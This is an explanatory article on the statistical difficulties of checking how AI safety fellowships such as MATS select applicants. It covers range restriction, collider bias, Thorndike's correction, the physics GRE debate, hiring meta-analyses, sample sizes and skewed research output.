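# Statistical obstacles to validating how early-career AI safety researchers are selected

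## How programmes choose new safety researchers, and what it means to check the choice

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through fellowships, short training programmes that usually run for two to three months and pair each newcomer with an experienced researcher, the mentor. Far more people apply than the programmes can take, so each programme scores its applicants, admits a few, and usually keeps track only of those it admitted. Checking whether the scores picked out the right people is a statistical problem that medical schools and research funders also face, and small intakes and missing data make it hard to solve.

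### One round of selection at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is among the larger fellowships and has published an unusually detailed analysis of its admissions. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, most of them in Berkeley, California, and some in London. The mentors work in "streams", each with one research agenda. Each stream read its own applications until the summer 2026 cohort, when MATS first reviewed them centrally. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts.

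| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Got a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

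Applicants began with a form about their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) screened out the 212 people who clearly fell short of a minimum bar. It also produced a recommendation for every pairing of an applicant with a stream, from strong advance to strong reject. Mentors saw these recommendations later but made their own decisions, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*

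The heavier cut came next. A language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics. For the empirical track, which about three applicants in four had chosen, MATS combined the grades into a single number, the composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

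MATS multiplies an applicant's research-skills grade by a relevance factor before computing the composite score. The factor is 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. Suppose grades run from 0 to 100, and an applicant gets 80 for research skills, 70 for machine-learning engineering, 90 for software engineering, 60 for mathematics and 60 for soft skills. Their technical execution score is 35 + 27 + 12 = 74. With adjacent experience, their composite is 0.50 × 68 + 0.35 × 74 + 0.15 × 60 = 68.9. The same grades give 74.9 with direct experience and 58.9 with distant experience. The relevance judgement alone can therefore change this applicant's composite by 16 points, while the soft-skills grade can contribute at most 15.

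MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that about 600 applicants advanced on the composite. The table's count of 804 is higher partly because some people reached the mentors by other routes. For example, MATS advanced 14 based on a coding test and 118 more as "topped-up" applicants, whose composites were low by design.

The mentors made the decision from there. People applied to particular streams, and the mentors in each one tested or interviewed the applicants who interested them and drew up a ranked list. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 people who appeared on at least one list and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

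### What reviewers have to go on

Reviewers for these programmes mostly cannot read ten years of a candidate's papers, as a committee filling a senior research post can, because the programmes exist for people who have not yet done much research. MATS describes prior machine-learning experience as helpful but not necessary. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London in which teams of three or four write a paper, sets no specific experience requirement. Its past participants range from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google and people with doctorates in chemistry. Even when applicants have a record, it is often in something other than AI safety research and hard to compare with another applicant's.

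So reviewers rely on indirect signs. Mentors at MATS look at references, blog posts, open-source code and any publications. GovAI, a London organisation that researches AI governance, wants to know whether a candidate can prioritise between research directions and tell which are feasible. It tries to find out through a written submission, an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, a paid work test and an interview, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Some signs are only distantly related to research ability. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that in summer 2026 MATS scored applicants from 0 to 100 on how closely their ordering of AI risks matched a reference ordering, to judge whether they were working on safety for the right reasons. A high score might reflect careful thought or having read the same things as whoever wrote the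 reference.

Another weakness of written answers is that applicants can have a language model write them. MATS monitors for this and forbids it unless a test or form explicitly permits it.

The selection methods also change from one round to the next, so evidence about how well one year's score worked applies only partly to the next year's. Central review was new in summer 2026. The application for the winter 2027 cohort, which MATS closed in September, included a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.

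### Scores, outcomes and validity

A selection score is any number or grade that a programme gives an applicant before the decision, such as a coding-test result, a reviewer's rating or the composite. An outcome measure is whatever the programme later records as success, such as a mentor's rating of the fellow's work, a publication or a job in AI safety. Validity is how strongly the selection score is related to the outcome measure among all applicants, admitted or not.

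The two are easy to confuse when the selection process has several stages. An overview of the admissions analysis by MATS (2026), which dates from 10 May of that year, notes that no mentor ratings existed yet for the summer cohort. MATS therefore tested the composite mainly against the mentors' rankings of applicants. The comparison is useful for running admissions, since a composite that disagreed with every mentor would waste their time. But a mentor's ranking of someone they have not yet worked with is another selection score. If it agrees with the composite, two stages of selection favour the same people, and they may share the same mistakes. (For four earlier cohorts MATS does have ratings from mentors who had worked with the fellows.)

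The usual measure of validity is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the outcome rises in exact proportion to the score, at −1 it falls in exact proportion, and at 0 the two have no straight-line relation. In the made-up example below, six applicants compete for three places in a programme. The table gives each applicant's selection score and the ratings, from 0 to 10, that their research would earn a year later with and without the programme. No real programme could observe both ratings for the same person.

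| Applicant | Selection score | Later rating with the programme | Later rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 70 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 50 | 7 | 6 |
| F | 40 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation between the score and the rating is based on each person's distance from the average on both. The average score is 65 and the average rating is 6, so A is 25 above on the score and 2 above on the rating, while E is 15 below on the score and 1 above on the rating. Multiplying the two distances for each person and adding the six products gives 120. Dividing this by the square root of (sum of squared score distances × sum of squared rating distances), here √(1,750 × 28) ≈ 221, gives *r* ≈ 0.54. The score helps predict the rating, but it still puts B, who does poorly, well ahead of E, who does well.

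How much a given validity is worth depends on the selection ratio, the share of applicants whom the programme admits. For MATS in summer 2026 the ratio was 126 out of 2,203, or 5.7%. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve and a programme admits strictly from the top of the list, the people it admits will on average beat the average applicant by

gain = *r* × *i*

where the gain is in standard deviations of the outcome (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average) and *i* is the average score of those admitted, in standard deviations above the mean score. At a ratio of 5.7%, *i* is about 2.0. At a ratio of 33%, it is about 1.1. A score with a validity of 0.3 therefore buys a gain of 0.6 standard deviations in the first case and 0.33 in the second. A more selective programme gets more out of the same score, and it has more to lose if the score is worthless.

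According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate would be about 7% if only people who completed every stage counted as applicants, so a published acceptance rate means little unless readers know who was counted.

Other programmes are about as selective. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London with about 25 fellows in a cohort, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation among AI systems and people, chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applications, or 5.8%, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. SPAR, a part-time remote programme where people apply to individual projects, is easier to enter. SPAR's *Advice for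 applying* gives autumn 2025 acceptance rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and accepted applicants can be small.

### Picking well and training well

People often confuse whether a programme picked the applicants who would do best in it with whether it made them better. The first is a question of validity, and the second is about the programme effect, which is the difference the programme makes to a person's outcome.

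In the invented table, every applicant would gain exactly one point from the programme. Suppose the programme admits A, B and C, the three highest scorers, and a year later someone compares them with the three it turned away. The admitted applicants average 7.3 and the rejected ones, who went without the programme, average 3.7. The programme produced only one point of that 3.7-point gap. A, B and C would have been 2.7 points ahead without it, because selecting by score favoured stronger applicants. An evaluator who attributes the whole gap to the programme overstates its effect more than threefold.

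A programme can also select people well but teach them badly, or the reverse. One that admitted people by lottery but taught them very well would have a large effect, even though its selection had zero validity. If a programme selected very well but taught nothing, its alumni would go on to good careers that they would have had anyway.

Alumni surveys are of limited help. MATS has asked its former fellows how much they owe to the programme, but cautions that an answer is "the alum's subjective view, not a controlled estimate". Comparing one year's fellows with the next year's doesn't test the selection method cleanly either, because the applicants change too. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* makes this point about its own ranking rates, mentor ratings and publications.

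### The row that programmes see

Judging the selection alone means sorting the six applicants by the admission decision and by how well they would do in the programme, counting a rating of 7 or more as good.

| | Good outcome | Poor outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted** | A, C | B |
| **Rejected** | E | D, F |

The programme made two mistakes here, admitting B and rejecting E. It will learn about B but almost certainly never about E, because it normally sees only the top row. Even if it did track E down, it might not recognise the mistake. Without the programme, E's work earns a 6, just short of good, so the rejection would look correct.

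In summer 2026 MATS made offers to 126 applicants and turned away the other 2,077, so nobody can observe how most applicants would have done after a summer there. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If that counts as a good outcome and the same proportion of the 126 achieve it, about 95 of them will succeed. If 75% of the other 2,077 would also have succeeded after a summer at MATS, selection did no better than choosing at random. If only 5% would have, selection worked extremely well, because the people with offers succeed at fifteen times the rate of the rest. The 75% figure is the same in both cases, so it can't show how well selection worked. Even in the second case, MATS would have turned away about 104 people who would have succeeded, slightly more than the 95 it selected.

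Other programmes publish similar figures, which cover only the people they admitted. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, and Anthropic reports that it made full-time offers to over 40% of earlier participants in its fellowship.

Four obstacles make it hard to check how well programmes choose. Programmes usually study outcomes only among the people they admitted, whose scores lie close together, which weakens any correlation between scores and outcomes. Cohorts are small, often a few dozen people and rarely much more than a hundred, so chance alone can make a useful score look useless, or the reverse. Few programmes follow up with rejected applicants a year or two later. Finally, there is no agreed measure of later research quality, so a fellow whom a mentor rates highly may count as a failure by publications, or the other way round.

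## Why correlations shrink among admitted applicants

In the made-up table of six applicants, the correlation between the selection score and the later rating is 0.54. Among the three admitted applicants, A, B and C, it is −0.24. Chance can produce almost any correlation among three people, but even in a cohort of a million, the correlation would usually be weaker among admitted applicants than among all applicants. One cause is range restriction, the narrowing of scores among those admitted. The other is compensatory selection, in which strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another.

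### Admission on a single score

Suppose 2,200 people apply to a programme and it admits the 120 with the highest scores, or 5.5%, about the same share as MATS in summer 2026. It helps to express the score and the outcome in standard deviations from the applicants' average, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. If ρ, the Greek letter rho, stands for the correlation among all applicants, then each applicant's outcome is

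outcome = ρ × score + everything else

"Everything else" covers luck, the mentor and any ability the score misses. Its variance is 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.50, people who score two standard deviations above average will on average be one standard deviation above average on the outcome, and the variance of everything else is 0.75.

Admission reduces the spread of scores. On a bell curve, the top 5.5% starts 1.602 standard deviations above the average, and the mean score within that group is 2.026 standard deviations above it. The variance of the group's scores is 1 − 2.026 × (2.026 − 1.602) ≈ 0.141, so their standard deviation is √0.141 ≈ 0.376 times the standard deviation among all applicants. Statisticians call this ratio *u*.

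Admission on the score alone leaves the rest of the equation as it was. One more standard deviation of score still adds 0.50 to the expected outcome, and everything else varies as much among the 120 as among the 2,200. The variance of the outcome among the 120 is therefore 0.50² × 0.141 + 0.75 ≈ 0.785. A correlation equals the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the score and divided by that of the outcome, so here it is 0.50 × 0.376 / √0.785 ≈ 0.21. In general,

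*r* among the admitted = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

| Share admitted | *u* | A true 0.50 appears as | A true 0.30 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 33% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 5.5% | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Most of the shrinkage occurs before a programme becomes highly selective. If a programme admits half its applicants, a true correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.33 among those admitted. Admitting one-ninth as many lowers it only to 0.21.

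The score in this example works very well. The 120 people selected with it will average 0.50 × 2.03 ≈ 1.0 standard deviations above the average applicant on the outcome. An evaluator who measured a correlation of 0.21 among the fellows and used it in the gain formula would estimate a gain of 0.43 standard deviations, less than half the true gain.

### Trading one strength against another

Few programmes admit applicants based on a single score. In MATS's composite, a high grade in one area can offset a low grade in another, and the mentors then make their own trade-offs.

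A programme might add two scores, such as a technical test (X) and a rating of research judgement (Z), and admit the top 10% of applicants. If the scores are independent among applicants, their correlation is 0 in that group but −0.71 among those admitted. An applicant with an average X needs a Z of at least 1.81 to get in, while one with an X of 2 needs a Z of only −0.19, so among those admitted a low X usually comes with a high Z. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. A collider is something that two other things both influence, as X and Z both influence admission.

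The correlation of −0.71 follows from the variances of the sum and difference of X and Z. Admitting on the sum cuts its variance to 0.169 of its former value and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged. The variance of each score is the average of 0.169 and 1, (1 + 0.169) / 2 ≈ 0.585. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is (0.169 − 1) / 2 ≈ −0.415. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives −0.71.

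Now let success depend equally on both scores:

outcome = 0.4 × X + 0.4 × Z + everything else

The correlation between X and the outcome is 0.40 among all applicants but only 0.10 among those admitted. Among the admitted, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.585 − 0.4 × 0.415 ≈ 0.068, and dividing it by the standard deviations of X and the outcome, 0.765 and 0.857, gives 0.10. The narrower spread of X explains only a small part of the drop, since the formula for a single score would give 0.32 for the same spread. The rest occurs because admitted applicants with a high X tend to have a lower Z, which lowers their outcomes.

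If the true weights are 0.3 for X and 0.5 for Z, the covariance of X with the outcome among admitted applicants is 0.3 × 0.585 − 0.5 × 0.415 ≈ −0.032. The correlation is −0.05, compared with 0.30 among all applicants. The table below keeps these true weights and changes only the weights the committee uses to pick its top 10%.

| Committee's weights, X : Z | X's correlation with the outcome among the admitted | Z's correlation with the outcome among the admitted | Average outcome of the admitted, in standard deviations above all applicants |
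|---|---|---|---|
| Z only | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 3 : 5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| 1 : 1 | −0.05 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 2 : 1 | −0.13 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| X only | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

X looks best when the committee ignored it and worst when the committee gave it twice the weight of Z. If a committee using equal weights saw the correlation of −0.05 and dropped X, the average outcome of the people it admitted would fall from 0.99 to 0.88. Lowering the weight on X to three-fifths of the weight on Z would instead raise the average to 1.02. A correlation near zero among the admitted can therefore result from giving an informative criterion too much weight. If X had no bearing on the outcome, its correlation under equal weights would have been −0.29, so −0.05 is a sign that X is informative.

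Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, found the same pattern with a less tidy model. He simulated 100,000 students applying for doctorates, each with two unrelated traits called GRE score and research experience. The GRE, or Graduate Record Examinations, is a family of standardised tests long used in American graduate admissions. A student's performance depended on the product of the two traits plus random noise, so each trait counted for less when the other was low, and the GRE score had a true correlation of 0.50 with performance. Small admitted 23% of the students, roughly the ratio of Americans starting physics doctorates to those earning physics bachelor's degrees.

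When the simulated committee weighted both traits equally, the correlation between GRE scores and performance among admitted students was 0.20. When it gave the GRE double weight, that correlation fell to 0.03, while the correlation for research experience, the underweighted trait, was 0.43. Small then split the admitted students into a stronger and a weaker half, because a single department usually recruits from one part of the range. With the GRE weighted double, its correlation with performance in the weaker half was −0.30. A programme that looked only at its own students could therefore conclude that the test picked the wrong people.

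When Small replaced the sum with equally high minimum marks on each trait, the GRE correlation shrank less, to 0.36. The two traits also stayed unrelated among the admitted, because a student could no longer make up for a low mark on one with a high mark on the other. A programme that wants to learn from its own admissions therefore has some reason to prefer separate minimum marks to a sliding scale, although in Small's model the minimum marks fitted the students' actual performance less well.

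### Thorndike's correction and where it fails

A researcher who knows *u* can run the first formula backwards. Karl Pearson published the mathematics in 1903, and hiring researchers usually name the correction after the psychologist Robert Thorndike. With *U* = 1/*u*,

estimated ρ = *rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²)

For the 120 fellows, *r* is 0.212 and *U* is 1/0.376 ≈ 2.66. The numerator is 0.564 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.045 + 0.318) ≈ 1.128, so the formula gives 0.50, the true correlation. The correction also magnifies errors. If chance had moved the observed correlation to 0.11 or 0.31, the formula would give 0.28 or 0.66.

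The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The score and the outcome have a straight-line relation. If the line flattens among high scorers, perhaps because a test is too easy to separate them, the people admitted will show almost no relation and the corrected figure will be too low for the whole pool. If the line gets steeper near the top, it will be too high.
- Outcomes scatter equally around the line at every score. If the work of high scorers varies more than that of low scorers, which is plausible where a few people produce most of the important research, the correction will again give too low a figure.
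- The researcher knows how widely the scores spread among all applicants. Fellowships can usually meet this condition, provided they keep the scores of people they reject.
- The programme selected on the score itself and nothing else.

Admissions to AI safety programmes break the last assumption most obviously, because a mentor who has read a reference and held an interview doesn't choose by the composite alone. The two-score example shows how far off the correction can be. When the programme admits on the sum of X and Z, the spread of X among the admitted is 0.765 times its spread among applicants, so *U* is 1.31. With true weights of 0.4 and 0.4, the formula corrects the observed correlation from 0.10 to 0.13, but the true correlation is 0.40. With weights of 0.3 and 0.5, it corrects −0.05 to −0.06, but the true correlation is 0.30. The formula can't change the sign of a correlation, so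 it can only make a misleading negative one more negative.

If the programme has recorded everything it used in selection, a better method is to regress the outcome on X and Z together among the admitted alone. In a large enough cohort, this would give coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5, because regression compares people with the same Z and different values of X. If Z is a mentor's impression that nobody wrote down, no calculation on X will recover these coefficients.

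### GRE scores and physics doctorates

Physicists have argued about these problems with far more data than any AI safety programme has. In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) collected records on 3,962 students who started doctorates in 24 American physics departments between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of everyone who started one in those years. They tested whether undergraduate grades and scores on the Quantitative, Verbal and Physics tests of the GRE were associated with finishing the degree. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of finishing change with one measure when the others stay fixed.

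Undergraduate grades had a statistically significant relation to finishing in all four groups that Miller and colleagues analysed (all students, Americans, American women and American men). Quantitative test scores had one in two of the groups, and Physics and Verbal scores had one in none. Among Americans, the estimated chance of finishing was higher at the 90th percentile of the Quantitative test than at the 10th, by 12% for women and 9% for men. The difference for the Physics test was 7%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the usual criteria fail to predict who will finish, and that relying on them shuts out women and minorities. The American Association of Physics Teachers cited the study in its *Statement on Use of GRE for Admission to Graduate Physics Programs*, which urges physics departments to stop using the GRE.

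Weissman (2020) published a rebuttal, *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, in the same journal. One of his objections concerns compensatory selection. Miller and colleagues divided the departments into three tiers by national ranking and compared students within the same tier. But a student's tier depends on the strength of the whole application. A student with a poor GRE score in a top department probably had excellent letters or research experience, and one with a superb score in a low-ranked department probably had a weakness elsewhere. Weissman argued that comparing students within tiers therefore makes the test look like a weaker predictor than it is, much as admitting applicants on X + Z made X look weaker.

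In *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria"*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) replied by fitting a model without tiers. The slope for the Physics test was 0.0058 with a standard error of 0.0031 (P = 0.06), close to the earlier 0.005. They took this as evidence that the tiers had not distorted the earlier estimate. But the new model measures each student's score against the average of that student's own department, so it still compares people whom the same committee admitted. The trade-off between criteria takes place within that group, so the new model doesn't resolve Weissman's objection. A slope with a P value of 0.06 is also weak evidence that a test has no effect.

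Weissman's other main objection is that Miller and colleagues judged each test separately. The Quantitative and Physics scores have a correlation of 0.55 among the students in the study, and when two such measures enter one regression, each gets credit only for what the other can't explain. Either can then look unimportant while the pair matters a good deal. For all 3,962 students, one more percentile point on the Quantitative test raises the logarithm of the odds of finishing by 0.013 (standard error 0.004), and one more on the Physics test raises it by 0.003 (standard error 0.002). The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.42, according to the response. Someone one point higher on both therefore gains 0.016, and the standard error of that sum is

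√(0.004² + 0.002² − 2 × 0.42 × 0.004 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0036

The joint effect is about 4.4 standard errors from zero, where 2 is the usual threshold for significance. A student who scores 40 percentile points higher on both tests has about 1.9 times the odds of finishing.

Some of the numbers in the response support Weissman. Miller and colleagues compared their model, which included GRE scores, with one that used undergraduate grades but no GRE scores. They used a standard index of model quality on which a gap of six or more counts as substantial. The model with GRE scores was better by 7.6 for all students, but the model without them was better by 4.5 for the 402 American women. Miller and colleagues also said that they had ignored correlated errors when drawing the confidence intervals in their original graph, and that accounting for these errors would make the intervals about three times narrower.

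They also defended the study against the charge of range restriction. In the original paper they had said that their students covered the full range of physics test-takers. In the response they conceded a narrower range only for the Quantitative test, and put the spread of the middle half of their students at "about two-thirds" of that of all physicists who took it. Their own table gives 10 percentile points against 22, which is less than half. A narrow range of scores harms this study less than one that reports correlations, because selection on a score changes the correlation but not the slope. It does make the slope harder to estimate, so a real effect is easier to miss.

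Weissman is right that the study doesn't show the tests to be useless. Together, the Quantitative and Physics scores somewhat predict who finishes, even among students whom committees had already chosen partly on those scores. How well they would predict this among all applicants is unknown, since the data cover only people who enrolled. Their predictive value also depends on what counts as success. *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021) notes, in reviewing earlier research, that GRE scores correlate more strongly with graduate grades than with finishing. Whether departments should use the tests is a separate question, because even an informative test can do more harm than good. In the figures that Miller and colleagues published, women were 20% of American Physics test-takers but 11% of those scoring above 700, the minimum that about a quarter of departments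 advertised.

### How hiring researchers over-corrected

Researchers who study hiring have known about range restriction for over a century and routinely correct for it, perhaps too readily. Their usual method is meta-analysis, which pools many studies of, for example, how well interviews or ability tests predict job performance. Most of those studies report the spread of scores among the people hired but not among all applicants, so the researchers calculate an average *U* from the few that report both and apply it to all of them.

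Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that this average comes from the wrong studies. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants, hires some and rates their work later. In a concurrent study, it tests people who already work there. Only predictive studies have the applicant pool needed to calculate *U*. But workers in a concurrent study were hired some other way, perhaps by interview, which narrows the range of their test scores only to the extent that interview and test scores correlate.

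Different kinds of selection method usually don't agree much. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between two of them was about 0.50. If an employer hires half its applicants directly on a test, the spread of test scores among those hired falls to 0.60 of its value among all applicants, and *U*, the inverse, is 1.67. If it hires on another measure that correlates 0.50 or less with the test, the spread stays at 0.90 or above unless the employer takes fewer than about one applicant in ten. The proper correction is then under 10%, and smaller still after allowing for measurement error in the test. Applying 1.67 to a concurrent study therefore inflates the result.

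Sackett and colleagues concluded that the standard estimates of validity for most hiring methods were too high by 0.10 to 0.20. Most of the methods that had ranked near the top stayed there, and structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, moved into first place. The researchers admitted they had made the same mistake in their own work and taught it to their students. For concurrent studies without a credible value of *U*, they recommended no correction at all. Two years later, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined what the lower figures mean for employers who combine several methods, and other researchers published responses.

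Those responses disagreed about the lower estimates. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that most of the new estimates are in effect uncorrected, on the premise that most of the underlying studies were concurrent, and calls the recommendation "sensational". Another critic said the revised figure for general mental ability was also too low because Sackett and colleagues hadn't taken job complexity into account. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower estimates and called it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all.

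An example with invented numbers shows how much a correlation can shrink. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.40 with job performance among all applicants. An employer hires the half of its applicants who score highest on an interview, which has a correlation of 0.50 with the test and 0.30 with job performance, and then gives the test to the people it hired. Hiring only the top half removes 0.637 of the variance in interview scores, so the covariance between test scores and performance among those hired is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.637 ≈ 0.304. Dividing by the standard deviations of test scores and performance in this group, 0.917 and 0.971, gives a correlation of 0.34.

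| Treatment of the observed correlation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.34 |
| Thorndike's formula with the test's actual spread (*U* = 1.09) | 0.37 |
| Thorndike's formula as if the employer had hired on the test (*U* = 1.66) | 0.52 |
| True validity | 0.40 |

The old practice overshoots by 0.12, and leaving the correlation alone undershoots by 0.06. Sackett and colleagues are right that the old practice was the worse error in a case like this. Their critics are also right that a small change in the spread of test scores doesn't guarantee a small change in the correlation. The interview also selected for performance, which lowers the correlation in a way that doesn't show up in the spread of test scores. The correlation falls further as employers become more selective. If this employer took 5.5% of its applicants, as in the fellowship example, the correlation would be 0.32, and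 if the interview's validity were 0.50, it would be 0.24.

Fellowships can run both kinds of study. If a programme gives a new test to fellows who have already arrived, the study is concurrent, and the large correction for direct selection would exaggerate the test's validity. If a composite score decided which applicants reached the mentors, its correlation needs correcting, but Thorndike's formula doesn't fit here either because the mentors then chose on other grounds. In both cases the right adjustment depends on how each applicant got through, and the programme can work that out only if it has kept every score and ranking it used, including those of rejected applicants.

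## What small cohorts can and cannot show

Even a programme that kept every score would have few outcomes to compare them with. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* has 76 to 106 mentor ratings for each of the four cohorts before summer 2026.

### How far chance moves a correlation

Suppose a selection score would have a correlation of 0.20 with mentors' ratings if a programme could admit an unlimited number of similar fellows. The correlation in any real cohort will be higher or lower, depending on who happened to apply that year and how their projects went. Statisticians call this difference sampling error.

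They usually measure it with a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1915. A correlation can't go above 1 or below −1, so chance doesn't scatter estimates evenly on both sides of the true value. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near those limits until the scatter looks like a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

On the Fisher z scale, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. A correlation of *r* = 0.20 becomes z = 0.203, and with 60 fellows the standard error is 1/√57 ≈ 0.132. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.057 to 0.462, which converts back to correlations of −0.06 to 0.43. If a programme calculated such an interval for every cohort, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation.

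| Fellows | 95% interval around an observed 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| 30 | −0.17 to 0.52 |
| 60 | −0.06 to 0.43 |
| 120 | 0.02 to 0.37 |

With 15 fellows, the data are consistent with a selection score that predicts later performance very well, and also with one where higher scores go with worse performance. With 120 fellows, the confidence interval for the relationship between score and performance only just excludes zero. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many people.

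These intervals are approximate. Fisher's formula, the best known of the seventeen in *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014), assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, but admission removes the lower scores. MATS also reports rank correlations, which compare people's positions instead of their raw scores. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) applies Fisher's transformation to rank correlations too, but estimates the standard error differently.

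### How many fellows a check needs

A programme can also use the transformation to plan a study. To have an 80% chance of finding an interval that excludes zero, it needs

*n* = (2.80 / z)² + 3

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A true correlation of 0.30 requires about 85 people and one of 0.20 about 194. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from a brain research unit in Cambridge, gives a shortcut that errs slightly on the safe side, 8/*r*², or 89 and 200 people.

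Those numbers apply to people who were not selected on the score. Range restriction shrinks the correlation among admitted fellows, so the programme needs more fellows to detect the correlation. If it admits the top 5.5% on a score with a true validity of 0.30, the correlation among fellows is 0.117, and z is 0.118. The formula then gives about 570 fellows, or nearly five cohorts of 120.

| True validity | People needed without selection | Fellows needed after admitting the top 5.5% |
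|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 29 | 170 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 570 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 1,340 |

At two cohorts a year, accumulating 570 fellows takes about two and a half years if every fellow's records are complete. When MATS compared coding-test scores with mentors' ratings, it had both for only 57 to 71 fellows per cohort. At 70 per cohort, reaching 570 would take about eight cohorts, or four years.

A programme that didn't wait, and tested this score on one cohort of 120, would have about a 25% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.117. Schmidt (1992) noted that psychologists often worked with similar odds, missing real relations 50% to 80% of the time. When a study this small does detect the correlation, its estimate is too high. The estimate has to reach about 0.18 before its interval excludes zero, so chance must have inflated it by half or more. If programmes publish only the scores that pass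 this test, readers will overestimate how well those scores work.

The last column of the table assumes admission on the score alone. If a programme instead selects on something correlated with the score, the spread of scores narrows less. *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction* shows that the samples needed in that case are usually much smaller than under direct selection. Compensatory selection is a worse problem, because it can push the observed correlation to zero or below even when the true validity is 0.30. Adding fellows to the sample then only makes the biased estimate more precise.

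### When a few people produce most of the research

Mentor ratings run from about 1 to 10, so no single fellow can shift a cohort's average very far, but one prolific fellow can greatly raise its average research output. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors who write *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number who write one, which would mean that about 61% of authors write exactly one. Derek de Solla Price later derived a rule that half of all papers come from the most productive √N of N authors, or about 11 people in a group of 120.

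*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) calls Lotka's distribution too simple because an author's output rises and falls over time. But studies using other measures also find a strong skew. *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output* (2010) found that individual researchers' output over 40 years of Slovenian research mostly followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (2018), a study of Italian research, cites very broad evidence of skew in the quantity and impact of work. These findings describe whole national systems and literatures, so the skew among new AI safety researchers could be larger or smaller.

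If, for example, impact is log-normally distributed and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5, the top tenth of researchers produce 59% of the total, and the average is three times the median. The standard deviation of impact is then 2.9 times the average, so the average for a cohort of 120 would typically miss its true value by 2.9/√120, or 27%, through chance alone.

Suppose a new selection method raises average impact by 50%, a huge improvement. If a programme compared a cohort of 120 fellows chosen by the old method with 120 chosen by the new one, the expected gap between their averages would be only about as large as its standard error. The programme would need roughly 870 fellows under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Comparing logarithms of impact would cut that to about 215, provided the new method raised everyone's impact in the same proportion. But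 logarithms give less weight to the highest-impact fellows, so this analysis could miss a method that worked by finding a few exceptional people.

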